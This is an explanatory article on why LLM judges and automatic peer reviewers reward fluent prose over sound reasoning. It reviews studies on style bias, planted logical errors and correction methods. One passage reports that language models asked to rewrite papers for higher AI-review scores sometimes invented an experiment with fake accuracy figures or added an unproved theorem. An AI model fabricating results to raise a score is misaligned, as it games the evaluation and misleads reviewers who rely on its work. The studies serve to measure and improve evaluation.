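# Why LLM judges mistake fluent writing for rigorous argument, and the methods proposed to separate the two

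## How a language model judges a text, and what fluency and rigour mean

An LLM judge is a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, that people ask to score, compare or rank texts. These may be summaries, chat answers, student essays or research papers, written by people or other models. Researchers adopted LLM judges quickly because human readers are slow and expensive. Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, reviewed 3,334 conference papers on text generation and found LLM judges in fewer than 1% of those from before 2023 and in 46% of those from 2025. Human evaluation appeared in 43% of the 2025 papers. Only 16% of the 2025 papers checked a judge's verdicts against people's, about a third of those that used a judge.

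When an LLM judge gives a long text a single score, that score combines how well the text reads with whether its claims hold up. This becomes a problem when the score mostly reflects how well the text reads.

### What goes in and what comes out

Li, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs-as-Judges*, describe judging as a function. In slightly simplified notation,

$$(Y, E, F) = J(T, C, X, R)$$

where $X$ is the text or texts, $T$ the format, $C$ the criteria and $R$ an optional reference, meaning a correct or expert-written answer for comparison. The judge returns a result $Y$ (a number, a label or a ranking) and sometimes an explanation $E$ and feedback $F$ on how to improve the text.

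Judging formats differ in how many texts the judge evaluates at once. In pointwise judging, it scores one text. In pairwise judging, it compares two and picks the better one or declares a tie, and in listwise judging it ranks several. Pairwise judging picks up small differences, but the number of comparisons grows quickly, from 45 pairs for ten texts to 4,950 for a hundred. Pointwise judging requires fewer judgements, though scores can shift when someone swaps the judge model. The formats also don't always agree. Li and colleagues point out that a judge may give one answer a 5 and another a 4, then pick the second when comparing them side by side. It may also pick A over B and B over C without picking A over C. Researchers who find a bias in one format therefore need to test for it again in another.

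An unconstrained judge receives only the task and the text, with no rubric (a written list of criteria to apply), reference, source (the material the text was supposed to respect) or required intermediate steps. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) uses such a judge as its baseline. The baseline prompt contains the user's instruction and two candidate answers, and the other conditions add worked examples or a rubric. Many everyday prompts add only a short list of qualities, including accuracy, without defining them or asking the judge to check any claims before scoring.

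### Where the practice came from

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) is the usual starting point. The study collected answers from six chat models to 80 two-part questions and had both GPT-4 and 58 people, mostly graduate students, pick the better answer in each pair. With ties left out, GPT-4 agreed with the human choice 85% of the time and two humans agreed with each other 81% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. With ties included, the figures fall to 66% and 63%, compared with 33% by chance. Leaving out ties removes many of the close calls, and the 85% figure is based on 859 of 1,343 votes.

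These figures measure agreement with people's preferences between answers. A reader who misses an error may well prefer the flawed answer, and a judge that misses the same error will agree with that reader, so a judge can have high agreement without catching any errors.

Zheng and colleagues themselves found evidence for this worry. On ten maths questions, each judged with the answers in both orders, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 judgments. When the prompt told it to solve the problem first, the failures dropped to 6. When it solved the problem separately and was then given its solution as a reference, they dropped to 3. Inability to solve the problems does not fully explain such failures. In one puzzle, oranges cost more than apples and less than bananas, and both candidate answers denied that bananas cost the most. GPT-4 called both answers accurate, although it solved the puzzle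 correctly when asked to do so separately.

In another case from the paper, one model gave a garbled, repetitive answer about what happens when the US central bank buys bonds. A second model gave three tidy examples, one of which had mortgage rates rising, although bond buying normally lowers them. GPT-4 reasonably chose the tidy answer, as most people would, but also described it as accurate. GPT-4 in 2023 was far weaker than today's models, so we can infer little about current judges from its failure rates. But for any model, choosing the better answer is a different task from noticing what is wrong with it.

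In *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) make the same point in terms of measurement theory. Agreement with human ratings is evidence of convergent validity, which means that two measures of supposedly the same thing move together. It does not establish discriminant validity, which requires that the measure not also pick up something else. Agreement also depends on which humans give the ratings. In *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024) tested 11 models, including GPT-4o, on 20 datasets. Where the ratings were graded, every model's scores followed non-experts' ratings more closely than experts'. They speculate that non-experts and models both rely on surface features.

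### Fluency, rigour and their neighbours

Fluency is how well a text reads, regardless of the quality of its claims. It covers grammar, flow, structure, tone and formatting. Rigour is the degree to which a text's claims are true, backed by evidence and connected by valid steps.

The research literature often uses "fluency" more narrowly. *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?* (2024) applies it to individual sentences, and *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework* (2024) separates it from coherence, which is how well the whole text flows. The broad sense covers both, since a judge reading a ten-page paper meets them together. Chehbouni and colleagues found that usage varied even among three papers that tested LLM judges on the same set of rated news summaries. One gave the judge no definition of fluency, one wrote its own, and the third kept the original wording but labelled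 the bottom of the scale "disfluency", a term for disrupted speech. A judge can be swayed by good prose and still measure fluency poorly. Yang and colleagues found that judges' fluency scores typically correlate with people's at about 0.4 or lower, perhaps partly because the term is used inconsistently.

*The Human Evaluation Datasheet 1.0* (Shimorina and Belz, 2021) distinguishes grammaticality, which has an upper limit, from fluency, which does not. A text with no grammatical errors cannot become more grammatical, but it can always read better.

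Several other qualities sit close to these two:

- **Clarity** is how easily a reader can tell what a text claims. A fluent paragraph can glide along without committing to anything, and a clumsy one can be blunt and unmistakable.
- **Persuasiveness** is an effect on readers. Good evidence can produce it, and so can a confident tone.
- **Length** is a word count. Longer texts have room for more evidence and also for more padding.
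- **Factual accuracy** is one part of rigour. A text can consist entirely of true statements and still draw a conclusion that they do not support.

### One paragraph, four ways

Fluency and rigour tend to go together because careful people often take care over both, but a text can have one without the other. The invented paragraph below has four versions, each combining a fluent or clumsy opening with a sound or unsound ending.

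| | Fluent | Clumsy |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | A bus company drew lots to pick 50 of its 100 buses and fitted them with a new brake pad. Within a year the pads had worn out on 8 of those buses, against 24 of the rest. In this fleet, then, the new pad probably lasts longer. | Bus company it drew lots, 50 buses from its 100, these ones getting brake pad that is new. Worn out in one year: on 8 of these, on rest 24. So in this fleet new pad is lasting longer, probably. |
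| Sound ending | The trial did not record accidents, so it leaves open whether the pad makes buses safer. | Accidents the trial was not recording, so if buses is safer by the pad it leaves open. |
| Unsound ending | The trial did not record accidents, but it does establish that the pad makes buses safer. | Accidents the trial was not recording, but that buses is safer by the pad it does establish. |

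The unsound text in the fluent column replaces four words of the sound text with four others and keeps its grammar, tone and length. This is a counterfactual edit, a small, controlled change to one property that holds the others fixed. The texts in the clumsy column make the same claims as their fluent counterparts in worse prose.

### Internal and external errors

The unsound ending contains an internal error, which is a fault that a reader can find from the text alone. It draws a conclusion about safety even though, according to the same paragraph, nobody recorded accidents. Overclaiming is a common form of internal error, and Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) distinguish two kinds in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*. A claim can cover too many situations ("on any bus"), or it can express too much certainty ("certainly" where the evidence supports "probably").

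Suppose the company's maintenance log lists 18 refitted buses with worn pads, but the number in the paragraph is 8. This is an external error, which someone can detect only by comparing the text with something outside it. The paragraph is just as fluent and coherent with the wrong number. Shimorina and Belz make a similar distinction when they ask whether evaluators assess a text in its own right, which requires only the text, against the input it was written from, or against an outside body of knowledge.

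An unconstrained judge has all the text it needs to find an internal error, so if it misses one, it has misread the text or reasoned badly. Whether it catches an external error depends on what it learned in training. A good model may recognise from memory that the claim about bonds and mortgage rates is wrong, since it contradicts any economics textbook. But no model, however capable, can know what is in a bus company's log that it has never seen.

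### Conflation as a testable claim

To say that a judge conflates fluency with rigour is to make two predictions. Write $s(f, r)$ for the score of a text with fluency $f$ and rigour $r$. Then

$$s(f_{\text{high}}, r) > s(f_{\text{low}}, r) \quad\text{and}\quad s(f, r_{\text{damaged}}) \approx s(f, r_{\text{sound}}).$$

The score rises with style when the content stays fixed, and it fails to fall when someone damages the content and keeps the style.

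The first prediction counts against the judge only when people read the score as a measure of rigour, because better prose may fairly earn a higher score if the prompt asks for overall quality. The second counts against the judge either way, because a conclusion that contradicts its own evidence makes a text worse under any sensible idea of quality. Testing only one prediction can mislead, since a judge that gives every text a 7 would show no bias towards style but would also fail to detect bad arguments.

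Chen and colleagues require a valid verdict to stay the same when an edit preserves the property being judged, and to change when a minimal edit alters that property. They argue that earlier work had concentrated on the first requirement, documenting how length, format and register sway judges. In their August 2026 tests, judges held to a high standard of stability scored 0.945 for stability under edits that preserved the property and 0.319 for responsiveness to edits that changed it.

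A judge's style and content scores should rise together to some degree, because students who write well often argue well. A correlation between them therefore doesn't by itself show that the judge confuses the two. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) examined halo, the tendency of one overall impression to colour a rater's scores for separate traits. The judges' raw trait scores correlated at 0.48 to 0.79, compared with 0.54 to 0.74 for trained human raters on a public essay collection. Most of that correlation is real overlap in ability. A statistical correction brought the judges' average down to 0.26, but the corrected figures for the same human raters ranged from about zero to 0.59, depending on how the analysts calibrated them. A controlled edit avoids the need to separate halo from real overlap, because the experimenter knows exactly what changed.

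### Counting hits and misses

Once researchers know which texts are faulty, they can treat the judge as a detector. A judge that gives scores needs a cut-off, below which its score counts as a flag. Take 100 texts, 20 of them faulty, and three imaginary judges:

| Judge | Faulty texts flagged (of 20) | Sound texts flagged (of 80) | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Balanced accuracy | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
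| Passes everything | 0 | 0 | 80% | undefined | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Lenient | 4 | 4 | 80% | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.575 | 0.19 |
| Strict | 14 | 16 | 78% | 0.47 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.42 |

Precision is the share of flagged texts that are actually faulty, and recall is the share of faulty texts that the judge flags. The strict judge ranks last on plain accuracy, behind a judge that never flags anything, because sound texts outnumber faulty ones four to one. Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and the share of sound texts that the judge doesn't flag, so the lenient judge scores (0.20 + 0.95) / 2 = 0.575. Random guessing scores 0.5 on average, whatever the ratio of sound to faulty texts.

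Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, show why this measure suits the job of comparing models. Suppose two models produce faulty texts at rates that differ by $\Delta x$. The difference a judge reports will on average be

$$\Delta y = (\text{recall} - \text{false-alarm rate}) \times \Delta x,$$

and the bracket equals twice the balanced accuracy minus one. If the true gap is 10 percentage points, the strict judge shows 5 and the lenient judge 1.5. In their 100,000 simulated comparisons, choosing a judge by balanced accuracy picked the one that ranked models best 75.2% of the time, against 67.5% for plain accuracy.

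Balanced accuracy doesn't show what share of a judge's flags are false alarms. If only 2 texts in 100 were faulty, the strict judge's balanced accuracy would still be 0.75, but about 14 of every 15 flags would be wrong. Anyone who has to follow up the flags therefore also needs to know the judge's precision, the share of flagged texts that are actually faulty.

Cohen's kappa corrects agreement for chance: $\kappa = (p_o - p_e)/(1 - p_e)$, where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. The lenient judge agrees with the answer key on 80% of texts. Since it flags 8% of texts and 20% are faulty, the agreement expected by chance is 0.08 × 0.20 + 0.92 × 0.80 = 75.2%, and kappa is 0.19. Bavaresco and colleagues found that the best models they tested, GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B, averaged a kappa of 0.28 against human labels, with wide variation between datasets. Kappa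 suits comparisons between two fallible raters. Collot and colleagues advise against it where the right answers are known, partly because it can fall towards zero when one class is rare.

Developers sometimes report a judge's consistency instead of these numbers, but consistency measures something different. The lenient judge could return the same verdicts on every rerun and still accept 16 of the 20 faulty texts. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) warns that a standard reliability coefficient can rise when a judge's errors cluster together. It recommends publishing false-accept and false-reject rates, measured against known answers, for each line of a checklist as well as overall.

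## Does better style raise the score when the content stays the same?

An experimenter can test the first prediction by changing a text's style, keeping its substance the same and checking whether the score changes. *Style Wins, Substance Loses* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this with 600 scientific ideas from papers at NeurIPS and ICLR, two large machine-learning conferences. The language model DeepSeek-V3 produced the variants, giving 15 versions of each idea. Six LLM judges then scored the versions for novelty, feasibility, significance, rigour and clarity. The resulting benchmark, SciStyleBench, dates from August 2026.

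Nine of the 15 versions keep the substance fixed by design. They are the original, a paraphrase, a plain version without rhetoric, five styled versions (longer, more visionary, more confident, more emphatic about novelty, more emphatic about applications) and "Ultimate Hype", which blends three of those styles. The other six remove, damage or enrich the substance, some with extra styling, to test whether judges detect the change.

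The judges worked in three settings. In the first, they saw only the idea. In the second, they also saw titles and abstracts from a fixed pool of papers in the same field. In the third, they saw the idea with the titles and abstracts of the 50 papers most relevant to it. All versions of an idea came with the same papers in the same order, so the papers can't explain differences in score between versions. Each setting had 9,000 texts to score.

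### How far the scores moved

Ji and colleagues measure sensitivity to style with a Style Bias Index. For a version in style $p$,

$$\text{SBI}(p) = \mathbb{E}\,\big|\,(J_p - J_{\text{plain}}) - (J_{\text{paraphrase}} - J_{\text{plain}})\,\big|,$$

where $J$ is the judge's score and the average runs over ideas and the five dimensions. The plain score cancels out, which leaves the average gap between a styled version and a neutral paraphrase. The paraphrase serves as a control because any rewording may shift a score a little.

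Because the index uses the absolute value of the change, a hyped version that loses half a point counts the same as one that gains half a point. The index therefore shows that style affects the judge's scores, but not whether it raises them. It also includes noise, so a judge whose scores vary from run to run would have an index above zero even if it ignored style completely.

Four of the six judges were general-purpose models, and their index averaged 0.566 across the three settings. The index ranged from 0.28 for Qwen3.5-27B to 0.98 for Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024. Clarity scores changed most, by 1.185, followed by feasibility scores, which changed by 0.702. If the five dimensions carry equal weight, scores for novelty, significance and rigour changed by about 0.31 on average.

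The paper measures how far each family of style moved ideas in the ranking. Rhetorical restyling moved them by 1.9 places on average, changes to substance or logic by 2.9, and mixtures of the two by 3.7. Judges did respond to substance, but rhetoric alone had about two-thirds as much effect. Restyling also changed membership of the top five by 4.6% relative to the plain versions, and membership of the top thirty by 15.9%, which matters when a judge is used to decide which ideas get money or laboratory time.

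Giving the four judges papers retrieved for each idea seems to have made them less responsive in general. Their average index fell from 0.73 to 0.32, mostly because of Llama-3.1-8B. But when two versions differed in substance, they scored the better one higher in only 44% of pairs, down from 54% without any papers.

### Papers rewritten for a higher score

Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, measured whether rewriting a paper raised or lowered its score, and by how much. They had language models rewrite 60 random papers from ICLR 2026 to get higher scores, then compared AI reviewers' scores before and after. They tested 24 conditions, combining two rewriting models, four versions of the request and three reviewer models (GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5).

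Scores rose by an average of 0.45 points on a 1-to-10 scale, and the rise was statistically significant in nearly every condition. With every reviewer model, more papers' scores rose than fell. A 6 means marginally above the acceptance threshold and an 8 means a clear accept, so the average gain is a little less than a quarter of the gap between them. A gain of that size could change the decision on a borderline paper but wouldn't get a weak one accepted.

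The rewriting models ran no new experiments. They increased hedging words by a net 78% and words of emphasis by 45%, so the papers became both more cautious and more assertive. Baumann and colleagues attribute the higher scores to style, but their own inspection showed that some content had changed too. They read five papers whose scores had risen by at least a point and found mostly stylistic changes, but one paper had gained a made-up experiment with invented accuracy figures, and another had gained a new theorem with no proof.

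The 0.45 is therefore best read as the combined effect of better presentation and some fabricated content, in unknown proportions. An invented result is an external error, so the AI reviewers had little chance of catching it. Part of the increase may also come from models favouring text from their own family. Both rewriting models were from OpenAI's GPT family, and the GPT reviewers tended to raise their scores more than Claude did, which fits earlier evidence of this bias.

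### Formatting and length

Formatting is easier to isolate, because an experimenter can remove headings and bullet points without changing the claims. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026, *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*) did this for answers to 50 questions. Each judge compared a version in markdown (markup for headings, lists and bold type) with a plain-prose version of the same content. It saw every pair in both orders and could declare a tie.

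In a separate set of pairs, one answer was a padded version of the other. Padding raised the average length from 64 words to 178 without adding facts. The bias score is the share of verdicts for the markdown answer (or the longer one, in the padded pairs) minus the share for the other answer. A score of 0 means no net preference, and 1 means the judge chose the markdown or longer answer every time. The tests ran from April to June 2025.

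| Judge | Markdown over prose | Longer over shorter |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 |

"Style bias" in this study refers only to a preference for markdown, so the 0.76 is weak evidence about the effect of eloquence. The preference also varied by topic. Claude Sonnet 4 always chose markdown for maths and factual questions but had no net preference in creative writing, where GPT-4o tended to prefer prose.

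Some judges preferred longer answers and others shorter ones, so a fixed penalty for length would correct the first group and make the second worse. Judges that preferred padding could still recognise real content. When Soumik cut 25 thorough answers to about 40% of their length, all five judges preferred the full version in 88% to 100% of cases.

Position bias, a preference for whichever answer comes first, was at most 0.04, but Soumik measured it with two identical answers, which a judge can call a tie. Order still mattered on real pairs of answers. When the study recorded a tie whenever a judge's verdict changed with the order, the share of ties rose from 3–4% to 13–21% for every judge except Claude, which already declared many ties.

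### What corrections do, and what they leave alone

Soumik compared nine ways of running a judge, including a minimal baseline prompt. Some change what the judge must write before its verdict. A chain-of-thought prompt asks for step-by-step analysis, and a rubric prompt asks for scores on five criteria. Others run the judge more than once. A position swap repeats the comparison with the answers in reverse order and keeps the verdict only if both runs agree. The "combined budget" procedure combines all three by asking for reasoning and criterion scores in one prompt, then running that prompt in both orders.

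The yardstick was agreement with human preferences on 400 comparisons from MT-Bench, the question set that Zheng and colleagues introduced. Three gains survived a statistical correction for the number of tests:

- The combined procedure raised Claude Sonnet 4 from 58.0% to 69.5%.
- It raised Gemini 2.5 Flash from 63.5% to 71.0%.
- Chain of thought alone raised Claude to 65.2%.

Flash's gain with a position swap and Llama's gain with the combined procedure were smaller, and were significant only before that correction. No method significantly helped Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-4o, and the rubric prompt alone did not significantly help any judge.

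These percentages include agreement that would occur by chance. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (June 2026) evaluated 21 judges and found that correcting for chance lowered agreement on MT-Bench by 33 to 41 points. The best result in Soumik's study, 71.0%, corresponds to a chance-corrected agreement (kappa) of 0.549.

Under the combined procedure, Claude's agreement with people rose by 11.5 points, but its preference for markdown also rose, from 0.68 to 0.73, so the gain did not come from reduced style bias. Chain of thought reduced Claude's preference for markdown to 0.49 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 0.76 to 0.60. But it also moved GPT-4o from near neutrality on length (−0.04) to a clear preference for longer answers (+0.26).

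The methods ranked differently on LLMBar, a test closer to error detection that pairs a clearly better answer with a superficially appealing one. On 200 of these pairs, chain of thought raised Claude's accuracy from 74% to 87%. The combined procedure, which had raised Llama's agreement with human preferences by 4.5 points, lowered its accuracy here from 66.5% to 53.5%. Position swaps alone lowered accuracy by 6 to 11 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Llama, because turning every disagreement into a tie discards correct verdicts when one answer is clearly better.

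A toy model shows why less style bias need not bring more error detection. Suppose a judge's score is

$$s = \alpha f + \beta r,$$

with $f$ for fluency and $r$ for rigour. Between two texts, the judge prefers the more rigorous one when its advantage in rigour, multiplied by $\beta$, exceeds its rival's advantage in fluency, multiplied by $\alpha$. Lowering $\alpha$ rescues the cases in which polish had outweighed a difference the judge could see. It does nothing for $\beta$. If $\beta$ is close to zero, a judge without style bias has almost nothing left to go on.

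SciStyleBench includes OpenReviewer, a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained to review papers. With the fixed pool of papers as background, its style index was 0.078, the lowest of any direct judge in that setting. But it also never scored the better idea higher in the pairs where the substance differed. Ji and colleagues interpret this as score collapse, meaning that the judge gives nearly everything the same mark.

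The proposed remedy, SciStyleExtractor, works on both terms. It is a small trained model that reads the text first and passes the judge the type of style, how far it departs from neutral writing, and an instruction about what to disregard. The judge stays unchanged. The table averages the three settings. "Substance recognised" is the share of pairs in which the judge gave the version with better substance a higher score.

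| Judge | Style index, direct | Style index, with extractor | Substance recognised, direct | Substance recognised, with extractor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.64 | 0.38 | 80% | 89% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.98 | 0.62 | 14% | 57% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.28 | 0.51 | 46% | 88% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.37 | 0.49 | 62% | 69% |
| Average | 0.57 | 0.50 | 50% | 76% |

The extractor helped the judges detect differences in substance more than it helped them ignore style, and it made the two larger judges more sensitive to style. With the extractor, Qwen3.5-27B went from missing more than half of the differences in substance to catching most of them. Comparing the two set-ups on style bias alone would therefore have favored the worse judge.

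Prompting the judges to consider the influence of style before scoring had little effect. The average style index rose from 0.566 to 0.581, and substance recognition rose from 50% to 55%.

Ji and colleagues also report contests between a strong idea in plain prose and a weak one written persuasively. With the extractor, judges chose the strong idea in 90% of these, up from 55%. But the weak idea always has the flashier prose, so a judge can choose correctly just by marking down flashy prose. Something like this happened when a general-purpose model supplied the style warnings instead of the trained extractor. Qwen3.5-4B then chose the strong idea in every contest, but its style index doubled to 1.28 and it recognised better substance in only half of the ordinary pairs, down from 80%.

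### Whether the extra score is undeserved

Some of the extra score may be fair, since a reviewer can check a well-organised method more easily. The preference for markdown may also be partly reasonable, since it was strongest for technical answers, where lists and headings help most. So the large shift in SciStyleBench's clarity scores isn't evidence of a fault. The shift in feasibility scores is harder to defend, because describing an experiment in grander terms doesn't make it easier to carry out.

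Even when judges are asked for separate scores, clear writing may still raise their scores on other criteria. *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (2025) reports correlations above 0.93 between judges' scores on supposedly separate criteria. Good qualities do overlap, but with correlations this high, the scores can capture very little difference between the criteria.

Google addressed this problem in its October 2026 guidance on auditing judges. According to *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026), the company recommends giving each criterion to a separate judge, so that polish can't affect the accuracy score, and comparing the verdicts of at least two models. It also advises teams to run the same judge repeatedly on the same text and to measure agreement with human experts, corrected for chance. Repeated runs would also help with SciStyleBench's index, since they show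 how much a score moves when the text stays the same.

A rewrite may also change the content unintentionally. For SciStyleBench, two annotators examined 320 pairs of source ideas and rewrites. They judged that 93.1% preserved the scientific substance and 90.9% kept the same perceived quality. In a breakdown of 240 pairs by style, the most extravagant style, "Ultimate Hype", preserved the substance least often, in 87.5% of rewrites, compared with 97.5% for paraphrases.

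The substance changed in too few pairs to explain the whole effect. If the 6.9% of pairs with altered substance caused the entire average shift of 0.566, their scores would have to shift by about eight points on average, on a ten-point scale. Smaller changes that the annotators let pass could still contribute.

The "overconfident" style is also questionable by definition, because it states the same claims with more certainty and Chen and colleagues count excess certainty as a form of overclaiming. A judge that lowers the score of such a version may be right, yet the index counts the drop as style bias. Soumik's markdown test avoids this problem because its two answers differ only in layout, and the preference has a clear direction. It is the cleanest evidence here that presentation alone can win a comparison, although it covers only a narrow kind of presentation and models from 2025.

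Human graders respond to style too, so a judge's preference might only mirror theirs. To check this, Soumik and one other person chose between the markdown and prose versions of 30 answers. They picked markdown 57% of the time, while GPT-4o picked it 53% of the time on the same pairs and the other four judges between 73% and 97%. The sample is tiny, and the two people agreed with each other on barely more than half of the pairs. Even so, the margin of error for the human figure reaches only about 70%, well below Gemini 2.5 Pro's 97%.

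No human reviewers scored the rewritten versions of whole papers, so we can't compare their scores with the AI reviewers' scores. Humans might also have raised their scores by 0.45. Baumann and colleagues reply that human biases differ between reviewers and partly cancel out, whereas AI reviewers tend to agree with each other. The same rewriting raised scores from all three models they tested.

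## Do errors lower the score when the style stays the same?

Researchers can test the second prediction by damaging a text's reasoning, leaving its prose intact and checking whether the verdict gets worse. Dycke and Gurevych did this with whole papers in *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, released in August 2025 and published in *Transactions of the Association for Computational Linguistics* in 2026. The judges were automatic reviewers, which use language models to read a paper and write a review, usually with a score.

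### What makes a paper sound

Before they could break a paper's logic on purpose, Dycke and Gurevych had to define it. Their model has four layers. The method produces results, the results support conclusions, and the conclusions support findings, which are what the paper offers as its contribution to knowledge. Write $C(f)$ for the conclusions behind a finding $f$, and $R(c)$ for the results behind a conclusion $c$. Then

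$$f \text{ is sound} \iff \text{every } c \in C(f) \text{ is sound, and together they support } f,$$

$$c \text{ is sound} \iff \text{every } r \in R(c) \text{ is sound, and together they support } c.$$

A result is sound if the method follows good scientific practice and could plausibly have produced it. A paper is sound only if all its findings are. Dycke and Gurevych assume that $C(f)$ and $R(c)$ contain nothing unnecessary, so one unsound result makes everything that depends on it unsound.

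In the bus company's trial, the counts of worn pads are results, and "in this fleet, the new pad probably lasts longer" is a conclusion. The claim that the pad makes buses safer is a finding that no conclusion supports.

Checking the method requires outside knowledge of how good experiments work, but a reader can check whether the results support the conclusions, or the conclusions support the findings, mostly from the paper itself. When they don't, the error is therefore internal.

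### Breaking one link at a time

GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, did the editing. It extracted each paper's logic, altered one element connected to the most important finding, and then changed the matching passages so that the text still read smoothly. There were three kinds of damage:

- A finding edit makes a claim outrun its conclusions, for instance by turning a correlation into a cause or dropping a condition. One paper reported that its speech model beat text-only baselines and earlier speech models. The edited version claimed that it beat all existing models.
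- A conclusion edit adds an outcome that no experiment produced. One method had raised accuracy on a maths test by 5%, and the edit added a further, invented gain of 7%.
- A result edit weakens or negates a result and leaves the conclusion standing. In one table, a consistency score of 0.907 became 0.807.

As a control, Dycke and Gurevych made a second set of versions with edits that don't change the science. These edits switch sentences between active and passive voice, swap American and British spelling, add a few language mistakes, or move tables and captions to the end of the paper. A reviewer that responds to faulty logic should react more strongly to the damaging edits than to the control edits.

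The 133 papers, all accepted at major AI and language-processing conferences, yielded 391 damaged versions and 540 neutral ones. The neutral edits changed slightly more text on average, so heavier editing could not explain a stronger reaction to the damaged versions.

### Twelve reviewers and an oracle

Dycke and Gurevych compared the review of each edited version with the review of the original on three measures: the number of soundness-related aspects discussed, the share of positive statements (sentiment), and the score. A reviewer that notices the damage should discuss soundness more, praise less and give a lower score.

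Of the 12 systems tested, nine were general-purpose models with a reviewing prompt, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3. Two used models trained on peer reviews, and one had several model instances examine different aspects of the paper. No system showed a significant difference between the effects of damaging and neutral edits on aspects, sentiment or score.

To rank the systems, the study divided the difference between the two average effects by the usual spread under neutral edits:

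$$z = \frac{|\text{average change}_{\text{damaging}} - \text{average change}_{\text{neutral}}|}{\text{standard deviation}_{\text{neutral}}},$$

averaged over the three measures. The best system, Reviewer2, reached 0.126. GPT-4.1 reached 0.078, and the lowest value was 0.018.

If every system fails a test, the test itself may be faulty, so Dycke and Gurevych also built an "oracle", a simulated reviewer that knew about each error. It paraphrased GPT-4o-mini's review of the original paper for every version. For damaged versions, it also added a comment about the error and lowered the score. The oracle reached a *z* of 1.702, with significant differences on all three measures, so they can detect when a reviewer notices an error and responds to it.

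The reviews were also unstable. When GPT-4o-mini reviewed a paper and then a neutrally edited version of it, the two reviews shared at most 57% of their combined assertions. For DeepReviewer, one of the trained systems, the figure was 27%. Changes in spelling, voice and layout altered the reviews, and broken logic did not measurably alter them further.

### What the null result can rule out

The study found no significant effect, but it could have missed a small one. A rough estimate, treating the 391 damaged and 540 neutral versions as independent, is that it had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.19 standard deviations, and a somewhat lower chance after the correction for testing many systems.

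A reviewer that matched the oracle on every damaged paper would average 1.7, far above that level. One that matched it on a tenth of the papers and overlooked the damage in the rest would average about 0.17, which the study could easily have missed. The result is therefore strong evidence that the reviewers don't usually notice and penalise broken logic, but it doesn't show whether they do so in one paper in ten.

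The edits may also be a weakness, since a small model made them. Three postgraduate researchers checked a sample and judged that 90.2% damaged the paper's soundness. If the rest were harmless, they would shrink a real effect by only about a tenth, which is too little to hide a large one. But the researchers often disagreed about which edits did damage, with an agreement score of 0.20 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

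Some edits may also be too slight to deserve a lower score. Machine-learning papers often make boasts like "outperforms all existing models", and a busy human reviewer might let one pass. Dycke and Gurevych did not give the damaged papers to human reviewers, so we can't tell from their study whether people would have done better. All 12 systems are also old now. Reviewer2 runs on Llama-2, which dates from 2023, and even GPT-4.1 is well over a year old.

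### Asking for the errors directly

A reviewer has to summarise a paper, weigh its novelty, comment on its presentation and choose a score, all in one response, so the systems might have found the errors if someone had asked them to look. *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) tested this with papers from ICML 2025, another large machine-learning conference.

Xi and colleagues had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro list each paper's main claims and plant errors that would invalidate them. Each model then searched for its own errors in a fresh session, and the researchers discarded every error it found. Together with other filters, this removed 61% of Gemini's errors and 93% of GPT-5's. The final benchmark has 713 papers with one planted error each. Five models read these papers and returned up to ten suspect passages per paper, most serious first.

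| Model | Error in first passage | In first three | In first ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 9.0% | 19.2% | 39.1% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner v3.1 | 5.9% | 16.3% | 35.2% |
| Grok 4 | 8.8% | 16.3% | 23.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.2% | 12.6% | 21.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.6% | 15.7% | 19.8% |

These figures are hard to generalise because the errors were filtered. GPT-5 found 39.1% of errors that a frontier model had already missed in one search, and it would presumably find a larger share in an unfiltered set. Even so, its first choice was right less than a tenth of the time, so a person using the list would often have to read several passages to reach the real error.

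Real errors are harder to collect because someone must already have found them. Zhang and Abernethy used papers that their authors had withdrawn from arXiv, a preprint server, with the withdrawal notes as the answer key. They asked models specifically to find errors, and Dycke and Gurevych put GPT-4o-mini's discovery rate at around 40%. The same model's reviews had shown no significant response to broken logic.

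Dycke and Gurevych attribute the contrast to the kind of error. A model can spot a mistake in a well-known formula by remembering the correct version, but it has to reason about the paper to notice that a conclusion goes beyond the results. That is plausible, but the prompts also differed, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the error type from the effect of the prompt. The answer key is also imprecise because, as Xi and colleagues point out, withdrawal notes often don't specify the error.

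In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, Alharbi (2026) planted 145 errors in 55 conference submissions, leaving the contradicting evidence elsewhere in each paper. Two open-weight models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, reviewed the papers with an ordinary prompt and again with an added instruction to cross-check claims against results, tables and figures. The instruction raised the detection rate from 12.1% to 22.2%. The models and errors were the same in both conditions, so the models could detect some of the errors they missed in ordinary reviews.

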